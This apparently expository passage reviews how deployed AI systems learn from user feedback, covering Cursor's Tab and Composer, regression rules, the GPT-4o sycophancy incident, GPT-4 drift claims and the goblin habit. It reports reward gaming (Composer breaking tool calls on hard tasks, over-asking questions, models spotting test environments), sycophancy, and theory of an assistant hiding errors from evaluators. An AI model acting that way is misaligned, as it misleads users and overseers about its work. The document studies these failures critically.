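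Fan and colleagues attribute the poor result to the ranking model, which overestimates how much people will like unfamiliar content. It overpredicted clicks by about 4% for familiar categories and 24% for unfamiliar ones that the service had deliberately promoted. Their alternative reuses videos that the model had scored highly for a user in the past 30 days but that the service had no room to show. Discovered categories rose by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%, with no significant change in total views. Taobao has used this method for more than six months.

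This is a good result for users who want variety, but the method is only partly exploration. It selects videos the model is already confident about, so the model may learn less from them than from random choices. Fan and colleagues did not measure whether the model's predictions improved.

*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) measures something close to regret in a live service. When a developer adds a new option to a running system, the algorithm may have to relearn from nothing which of the old options is best. In the live test, a version that kept its earlier knowledge reduced the share of displays that went to losing options from 64.1% to 50.6%. Engagement rose by only 0.19%. If both figures cover the same displays, moving 13.5% of them to the winner produced that gain, so the losing options were only about 1.4% worse on average. Showing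 them more than half the time therefore reduced engagement by less than 1%.

Recommendations suit exploration because a viewer can skip a poor video in a second and the service can try again with the next one. A poor code edit, by contrast, can take an hour to find and correct.

### Cursor Tab: learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has two models that learn from its users. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit as they type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on users' responses. Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Tab has to learn when to suggest nothing.

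In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. This threshold reflects the developer's judgement that one accepted suggestion makes up for as many as three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

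The training method, policy gradient, uses the random variation in the model's output. It makes choices that earned a high reward more likely and choices that earned a low one less likely. The calculation needs users' responses to the current model's own choices, so Cursor has to release each updated version before it can make the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Anyone who uses Tab takes part in the exploration, as there is no separate group of test users.

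The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, a figure invented for illustration, they would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 and rejected 700. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept 303 and reject 487. On these figures, programmers would get about as much help with 30% fewer unwanted interruptions.

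Cursor compares only the finished model with its predecessor. It does not report the performance of the versions in between, where a temporary loss would appear. Cursor also cannot observe whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion when Tab makes none, so the reward cannot reflect whether making none was a mistake. If the model wrongly learned to suggest nothing in a rare programming language, it would get almost no evidence of the mistake, like the learner in Lai and Robbins's theorem that never tries the alternative. The random variation helps only while the model still occasionally makes suggestions in that language.

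### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's other model, carries out larger tasks by editing files and running commands. Developers usually train such models in simulated projects, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. In March 2026, they described a training cycle that uses real programmers' reactions.

The cycle starts with the editor recording how people respond to the version now in use. Cursor converts billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these interactions into rewards. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights to increase the reward. Because the new version may be worse in unexpected ways, Cursor tests it for significant regressions. If the results are good, the company releases it and starts collecting responses to it.

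The full cycle takes about five hours, which is possible because programmers currently respond to most edits within an hour. Such a short cycle means the data comes from a version close to the model that Cursor is training. Data from an older version makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each update still needs a large amount of data, because individual responses are a noisy guide to whether an edit was good.

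The tests before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' work. According to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. The requests are also much shorter and vaguer, as real ones tend to be. But Cursor's engineers are not typical of all its customers, so the tests could miss a decline in a programming language that the engineers seldom use.

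A model may also behave differently in a test than in deployment. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then try tricks to earn a higher reward. Cassano was describing training, but the same ability would make pre-release tests less reliable.

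In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. If the 2.28% is relative, a share of 70% would rise to about 71.6%. The figures are Cursor's own and come without sample sizes, margins of error or the length of the test. Cursor also does not report how many new versions failed the tests before release, or whether any that passed turned out worse for users. The results suggest that the process led to a better model, but some versions along the way may have been worse, just as accuracy at the end of training did not show the drops that De Lange and colleagues found.

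The short cycle can limit some losses. If a bad version passes the tests and the next one corrects the problem, users have the bad version for about five hours. But Cursor expects the intervals between responses to grow as programmers leave the model to work alone for longer, and a bad version could then serve more people before there is evidence of the problem. A fast cycle does not protect users when the reward itself is wrong, because each new version may take the model further in the wrong direction.

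### Two ways to escape a penalty

Cursor found two such faults in Composer's reward. The first involved tool calls, the instructions the model uses to open files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Breaking calls on hard tasks could raise Composer's score while users got less help. Suppose, using invented figures, that Composer receives 80 easy tasks, of which it solves 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it solves 20%, for a total of 76 solved. If it breaks its calls on all the hard tasks, only the easy ones remain in the data, so the recorded success rate rises from 76% to 90% even though the number of solved tasks falls to 72. Cursor corrected the fault by counting broken calls as failures, which was easy to justify because no user benefits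 from a broken call.

The second fault is harder to judge. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes, so Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. The reward did not discourage it from asking more and more questions, and Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply if the company had not intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

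Asking the programmer a question is sometimes the right choice, however. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a discarded edit −1 and a question 0, and that Composer would succeed 40% of the time on each of two requests if it edited immediately. The expected reward for editing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 in both cases, so the model gets a higher reward by asking. In the first case, the programmer has asked for a date filter without specifying which of two dates to use, and an answer would raise the chance of success to 90%. In the second, the programmer has described a difficult bug exactly and no answer would help, so asking only delays the attempt and wastes the programmer's time.

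The reward and the fall in the share of responses with an edit are the same in both cases, so a developer who sees only that share cannot tell whether the model has become more careful or more evasive. For a sample of questions, the developer could have a shadow copy of the model make the edit without asking, then compare it with the edit that followed the programmer's answer. If the two edits are the same, the question was probably unnecessary. Even then, someone working on a live payment system might have wanted the model to check first, while someone building a prototype would not. Cursor does not report what rate of questions it now aims for or how it chose that rate.

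The usual measures of success would also be inconclusive. A model that avoids risky edits makes mostly safe ones, which users are more likely to keep, so the share of edits that stay in the code could rise. Cursor does not state whether it ran its A/B test before or after correcting the two faults.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks more readily than simulations do, because people who need working code notice when they do not get it. Each trick then reveals a fault in the reward. But this works only if the users' dissatisfaction reaches the developer. In the first case, Cursor was discarding the relevant records, and in the second, it credits its own monitoring for the discovery. Users' reactions can also reward the wrong behavior, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update in 2025.

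The problem also occurs in simulation. During simulated training, Composer 2 began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, and Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor also reports that the later Composer 2.5 learned unexpected tricks from training on a large number of artificial tasks. In simulation, however, no customer receives the bad results while the developer looks for the cause.

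### Rules that forbid regressions

Several systems published in 2026 release an update only if it makes nothing on a protected list significantly worse. Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, describe one that they use at the bank BMO to maintain an AI agent that audits documents submitted with mortgage applications. The underlying language model stays frozen. An update changes the written procedures that it follows, and the rule for accepting the new procedures P′ is

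S(c, P′) ≥ (1 − ε) × S(c, P₀), for every category c,

where S(c, P) is the success rate in category c with procedures P, P₀ is the set in use at the start of the round of updates, and ε is the tolerance. The usual tolerance is 5%, so a category with a success rate of 80% may fall to 76% but no further.

The three protected categories are routine cases, cases where the agent had stated things that were not in the documents, and special cases that the bank's policies do not explicitly cover. In one run, the rule rejected four of nine proposed updates. All four scored better on total accuracy and cost combined than a version the system had kept, but each reduced accuracy in at least one category by more than the rule allowed. The same rule would reject the update described earlier that improves a coding assistant overall but doubles its errors on database edits.

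Shu and colleagues also tried stricter and looser rules:

| Tolerance | Final success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 69–80% |
| 5% | 76.2% | 70–82% |
| No limit | 74.3% | 66–78% |

They conclude that a strict rule blocks useful intermediate steps, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when it always built on its best version. The intervals overlap too much to establish this. The strict rule did not reject more updates either, turning down only three of ten. The success rates are also generous, because a case counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

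The evidence is stronger for another part of the system, which keeps cases that earlier updates fixed and retests a sample of them before each new release. Shu and colleagues replayed four successive 15-day periods of feedback. The success rate on past cases stayed near 84% with the stored cases, but fell from 86% to 70% without them. Keeping the old cases did not noticeably slow learning on new ones. On cases that neither version had seen, the difference was about three percentage points and could be due to chance.

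The tolerance can still allow a gradual decline, because the system measures each category against its level at the start of the current round of updates. If a category lost the full 5% of its starting level in each of ten rounds, its success rate could fall from 80% to 48% without breaking the rule in any round. No such decline occurred in the four-round replay, but a minimum fixed across rounds would prevent it.

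Such rules may also block good updates. Suppose an update does no harm, but random variation has a 10% chance of making it appear to break the limit in each category. If the categories vary independently, the update passes about 73% of the time with three categories (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), but only about 12% of the time with 20. Protecting more groups of users therefore requires more test cases for each group, or the system will rarely change.

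Some systems limit how many previously correct cases a retrained model may get wrong. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) set the limit at two. They prefer a fixed number to a percentage because even one systematic failure deserves investigation. But two failures are 4% of a set of 50 cases and 0.04% of a set of 5,000, so the rule becomes stricter as the developer adds tests. In seven scenarios with artificial customer logs, their system maintained or improved performance, while simple retraining lost up to 43 percentage points. Their system also cleaned the data and mixed in old examples, so the rule may account for only part of the difference.

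A protected case can also become outdated. If the bank changes its policy on what counts as income, the old answer becomes wrong, and a test based on it will count the necessary change as a regression. The developer has to decide which past results to preserve, and the rule only enforces that decision.

*Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a system that returns a failed update to a language model with a record of what the update improved and what it broke. The model tries to write a version that keeps the improvement without the damage. If it cannot, the system keeps the old version. This makes the system less likely to lose a good idea because of a side effect. To save time, however, it tests at most two earlier skills for each update, one that seems at high risk and one chosen at random from those that seem safe. Damage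 to any other skill could go unnoticed.

Even a complete set of category scores can hide losses to individual users. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained a model on medical questions and examined its multiple-choice answers in other fields. Accuracy in those fields rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a rule based on the average would approve the update. But 7.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 4.4% had become right and 3.3% had become wrong, so the new version is worse for users who ask the questions in that 3.3%.

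Usama and Qadir reduced such unintended changes by training the new model to imitate the old one's answers outside the intended field, but one of their two models kept only part of its medical gain. The method works for outputs that a program can easily compare, such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even when the model stayed the same, and no update passed their test.

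## Incidents in which the measure of success was disputed

A rule against regressions works only if the developer has decided which changes count as worse. In three incidents involving OpenAI's ChatGPT, that decision was missing or disputed. An update in 2025 made the chatbot worse while its test results looked good. In 2023, researchers reported a steep decline that came largely from how they had tested. In 2025 and 2026, training spread a verbal habit that nobody had thought to test for. In each case OpenAI trained and released new versions, so the models did not change their own weights during use.

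### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened. The programmer Willison (2025), who had found the company's first statement lacking in detail, compared this one to a good report on a service outage.

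The fault arose in reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores the model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

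A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.2w. The flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds 0.4. If w starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.25, the honest answer still scores higher when each change is tested separately, but not when they are combined. This fits OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial by itself.

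Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users. It also A/B tested the new version with a small number of users. The results were good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that this version stood out among several candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

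These results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn favorable ones. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

Experienced staff also talked with each new version before release, and some thought this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were concerned about its tone but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem, but in both, OpenAI let the A/B results outweigh the staff's doubts.

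Users began to complain right away. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The March version that OpenAI had just restored was a questionable baseline. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. A regression test against the March version would have allowed as much sycophancy as that version had.

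OpenAI ended the decline by restoring an earlier version of the model, so this was not a temporary loss in the usual sense, where a model recovers by learning more. Further training on the same ratings would probably have made the flattery worse. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy a compliment and rate it highly, but still be worse off after weeks of hearing that every idea is brilliant.

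The incident shows that a model can pass its developer's tests, please the users in a trial and still get worse in a way that other users notice within a day. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI published no figures for how much sycophancy rose and did not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the problem disappeared. The amount of harm is also uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but did not tie these cases to the April update.

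OpenAI then changed its release rules. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception even if the A/B results were good, and to giving more weight to its testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* provides some evidence that its practice changed. It reports safety results, some from new test sets, for an update of the default model on 3 October 2025.

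The company still uses people's preferences in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the component that selects which model answers a request learns continuously from several signals, including how often users prefer a response. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

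### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Many people objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after a second round of protest that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality.

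The protesters judged success by different standards from OpenAI's. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some people had spent months fitting their work around its behavior, so even a more capable model could be worse for them. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

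Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Among the 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, the most common reasons were:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
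| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |

A language model sorted the posts by reason, and a post could count towards two reasons. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, so the figures describe committed protesters and cannot show how many of ChatGPT's users agreed with them.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations about matters such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times with each of three models, and had a language model score every answer from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, too small a difference to rule out chance. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.70), because it more often gave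 advice on matters better left to professionals.

The protesters may still have been right. The median empathy score was 9 for every model, which left little room for differences, and every model had instructions to be warm. Keeman and Keeman also tested a small GPT-5 model outside ChatGPT and used their own scoring tool. OpenAI responded to the complaint by giving later models a warmer style.

Even with these scores, which model is better depends on how much each quality counts. Keeman and Keeman give crisis recognition 30% of the total and advice safety 20%, which puts GPT-5-mini ahead, 9.20 to 9.07. If those two weights were swapped, both models would score about 9.20. The first weighting may be right for someone in danger, but a novelist who wants a lively writing partner may care little about either quality.

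In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o partly by usage, writing that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That share could be several hundred thousand people. It leaves out anyone who wanted the old model but did not pay for ChatGPT, and it does not measure how much each person would lose.

Other users wanted less warmth. When OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier, it reported no rise in sycophancy in its tests. A developer complained on the company's forum, in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that answers now included "Great question!" where they had not before. A single default personality could not satisfy both groups, as OpenAI had acknowledged after the April update.

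### The 2023 dispute over whether ChatGPT was getting worse

In the spring of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had deteriorated. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, including whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. In *Over just a few months*, Confino (2023) reported the result on prime numbers for *Fortune* as a fall from 98% correct answers to 2%.

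Within days, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither could do the task. The models that showed their steps usually listed the possible divisors without dividing by them.

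If a share q of the numbers in a test are prime, and a model is right on a share a of the primes and a share b of the composites, its accuracy is

q × a + (1 − q) × b.

A model that always answers "prime" has a = 1 and b = 0. One that always answers "not prime" has a = 0 and b = 1. Neither can tell primes from composites, but replacing one with the other can look like a collapse, no change or a great improvement:

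| Test | Always "prime" | Always "not prime" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 50% | 50% |
| All whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

Chen and colleagues responded by adding 500 composites. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84% in March to 51% in June. A switch from one fixed answer to the other cannot explain this drop, because always giving either answer would score 50% on the new test. The March version must have recognised many of the composites.

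The March version of GPT-4 may not have needed much mathematics to tell most primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a divisor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that answered "not prime" to these and "prime" to everything else would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 composites right, which is 84%. The March version's score matches this almost exactly. A model could therefore reach 84% without being able to test whether a number is prime, though the match does not prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut.

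The model lost a useful behavior between March and June, at least with this prompt, which asked it to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and its steps included checks for easy divisors such as 2 and 5. The June version usually gave only a one-word answer.

The code test had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy programming exercises directly to an automatic judge, and the share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had merely added text around its code, including marks that format code in a chat window. When Chen and colleagues removed the additions, the June success rate was 70%. The increase from March was 9 solutions, from 26 to 35, which is only modest evidence of improvement.

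Chen and colleagues had asked for the code only, and they still regard the extra text as a fault. Both measurements are accurate, but they suit different users. A person who copies code out of a chat window may not notice the extra text, while a company whose software runs the answer automatically would see most of its requests fail.

Strict formatting rules also produced an apparent improvement. In a test where a program used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia, correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with a later one. In at least one case, the March version found the right answer, but the program rejected it because it was in the wrong format.

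Whether other results count as losses depends on what a chatbot should do. The June version directly answered 5% of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21%, which Chen and colleagues treat as a possible gain in safety. It also answered 22% of opinion-poll questions, down from 98%, often on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions. The researchers count this as a failure to follow instructions, but a developer who did not want its chatbot to take political positions would count it as a success.

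In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. Part of their evidence again depends on strict scoring. GPT-4's success rate at answering yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, apparently because the June version capitalized the word's first letter. Performance also fell by 24% when they asked GPT-4 to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word. This is better evidence of a real decline, although the model handled simple instructions about equally well in both months.

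Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular one. In a talk in October 2023, they said they had still found no evidence that capability had declined. They accept that a change in behaviour can harm users just as much, since a prompt that took weeks to develop may stop working. The dispute does not settle the users' original complaint, because comparing two versions on a few narrow tasks cannot show whether ChatGPT had become less useful overall. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing old flaws as the novelty wore off. He also suggested that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story, because developers could not find out what OpenAI had changed.

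### The personality reward that spread goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward.

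ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had unintentionally favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

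OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. If mentions had tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the instructions, for example, they might have gone from 1 to 3 per thousand without them. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as examples in later training, so mentions of goblins in one round could lead to more in the next.

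This feedback made the habit hard to remove. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, deleted the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction not to mention them in Codex, its coding tool. A developer who restores an old checkpoint but keeps a faulty version's answers may train the same fault into the next model.

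OpenAI's evidence that the reward favoured these words is good, because it compared answers to the same tasks. The evidence that the habit then spread from the Nerdy personality is less direct. Mentions rose together in both conditions, but OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the reward. It also does not show that the goblins made ChatGPT less useful, and notes that some people found them delightful and others found them annoying.

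Better tests would have helped in the two earlier disputes. OpenAI could have detected the sycophancy in its April update with a test like the one its competitor Anthropic had developed in 2022. Including composite numbers would have exposed the problem with the original prime-number test. The overuse of "goblin" was harder to anticipate, since no developer can write a test for every word a model might overuse. OpenAI could instead compare how often each word appears in the answers of the old and new versions. This would detect the increase in "goblin", along with many harmless or welcome changes, but someone would still have to decide how often the model may use the word, just as Cursor had to decide how often Composer should ask a clarifying question.

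## Theory and studies of feedback that does not settle the right answer

When people disagree about whether a system has got worse, more feedback may not settle the question. Feedback removes some kinds of doubt about the right answer but not others, and it can make a system more confident in a wrong answer.

### Why the right answer can be unclear

Labels are recorded judgements of which answers are right, and random error is the easiest problem with them to solve. Suppose programmers press the wrong button in 10% of their ratings. If five of them rate the same edit independently, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But extra ratings do not help when the errors mostly go in the same direction. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, notes that if doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group of patients, a model that detects it correctly will appear to make mistakes in that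 group, and a larger dataset will repeat the bias.

Experts can also disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Trained pathologists often differ when they classify bone marrow cells under a microscope, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). If pathologists split 60 to 40 on a cell, asking more of them measures the split more precisely but does not resolve it. When developers record only the majority's answer, anyone who later reads the model's accuracy cannot see that the experts disagreed.

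Some outcomes are known only after users have given feedback. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* reports on software that warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Users called 37 of 134 warnings false. Final records existed for 20 of those 37 cases, and 4 of the 20 showed a kidney injury. In such cases it is better to wait for the records, because more opinions on the day of the warning could share the same mistake.

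The standard for a correct answer can also change. A drug safety alert can suddenly make a recommended treatment wrong, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that no past data then exist to retrain the system on the new practice. Changes in record-keeping are harder to notice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* warns that labels taken from hospital discharge codes may shift when coding policy does. After either kind of change, training on more old data only reinforces the outdated answer.

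Sometimes nobody has fully stated the goal. Suppose a coding assistant trains on projects whose automatic tests are all sound. "Make the program work" and "make the tests pass" then favour the same edits, so the data cannot show which one the developer wants. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, makes this point about training data in general. More projects of the same kind would not help. In a project with a faulty test, the two goals would favour different edits, but someone would still have to choose between them.

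Finally, a system can alter the outcome it is supposed to predict. If a warning leads doctors to prevent the event, the records cannot show what would have happened without the warning, however many patients they cover.

### Forty answers that were wrong but approved

Suppose users rate 1,000 answers from a coding assistant, and 40 of the answers are wrong but look right. The developer could train the assistant by either of two rules:

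| Answers | Number | "Reward what is correct" | "Reward what is approved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 900 | Reward | Reward |
| Wrong and rejected | 60 | No reward | No reward |
| Wrong but approved | 40 | No reward | Reward |

The two rules differ on exactly 40 answers. "Reward what is approved" matches all 1,000 ratings, while the other rule matches 960. Even if the learner treats 5% of ratings as random errors, each of the 40 mismatches multiplies the odds in favour of the approval rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Together they multiply the odds by 19⁴⁰, or about 10⁵¹. With 10,000 ratings and 400 such answers, the evidence for the wrong rule would be even stronger.

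Only information from outside the ratings, such as a test that runs the code, can favour correctness. If the developer tests a random 1% of answers, it will catch an average of one wrong but approved answer for every 2,500 answers the system gives. Arbital similarly calculates that a learner that receives feedback on 1% of its decisions makes an average of 99 bad decisions before one is corrected. Meanwhile, training on approval makes wrong but approved answers more common, as probably happened with flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

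### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. The usual theory assumes that the evaluator sees everything the system did. Lang and colleagues let the evaluator see only an observation o, such as a log file, and form a belief about what lay behind it. If V(o) is the total reward that the evaluator expects given that belief, the probability of preferring o to o′ is

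1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))),

where β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better option. The model also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values and, for the main theorem, unlimited comparisons and observations that depend on events without any randomness.

Under these assumptions, RLHF maximises how good the system's behaviour looks. Let J be the true expected reward, E⁺ the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. The apparent reward is then

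J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Its J is lower and its J_obs is higher, so its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both, as the theorem states. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ *deceptive inflation*, because the policy makes the evaluator overestimate it more. They call a lower E⁻ *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real value to make a better impression.

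Their example of inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. In an illustration with invented figures, an installation succeeds half the time, and the rewards are 6 for success, −5 for a failure with a visible error, −7 for a hidden failure and 0 for not trying. The assistant should leave errors visible, since that gives an average reward of 0.5 and hiding them gives −0.5. But an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is only a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −0.7, and hiding errors appears to give an average reward of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.65. Training will favour hiding errors unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above about 71%. If the evaluator is too suspicious, the assistant instead fills the log with unwanted detail to prove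 that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues then asked whether a developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could work out the right goal from the feedback. Sometimes this is possible, but sometimes several goals fit all the feedback. In the example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the assistant was set to hide errors in 10% of successes, the feedback determines only the average value of a success, which is 6. Both kinds of success could be worth 6, or a success with errors hidden could be worth 60 and an ordinary one nothing, since 0.1 × 60 = 6. Even unlimited comparisons could not distinguish these goals, and the second would lead the assistant to hide errors every time. In four small simulations, taking account of the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy three times, while ordinary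 RLHF never did, though the researchers attributed one of the three results to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025) offer a later answer in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They model beliefs about a few features that matter to the evaluator, because people do not form beliefs about every event in a long log. In an earlier experiment, evaluators watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could count their praise as a reward for grasping. Similarly, a developer who knew that users believed the 40 wrong answers were right could treat their approval as evidence for "reward what is correct".

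Lang and Forré prove that this method can recover the evaluator's values if the beliefs cover enough combinations of features. They suggest using large AI models to represent the beliefs, because nobody can write them all down. The work is purely theoretical, and the method requires finding out what evaluators believed, which may be no easier than finding out which answers were wrong.

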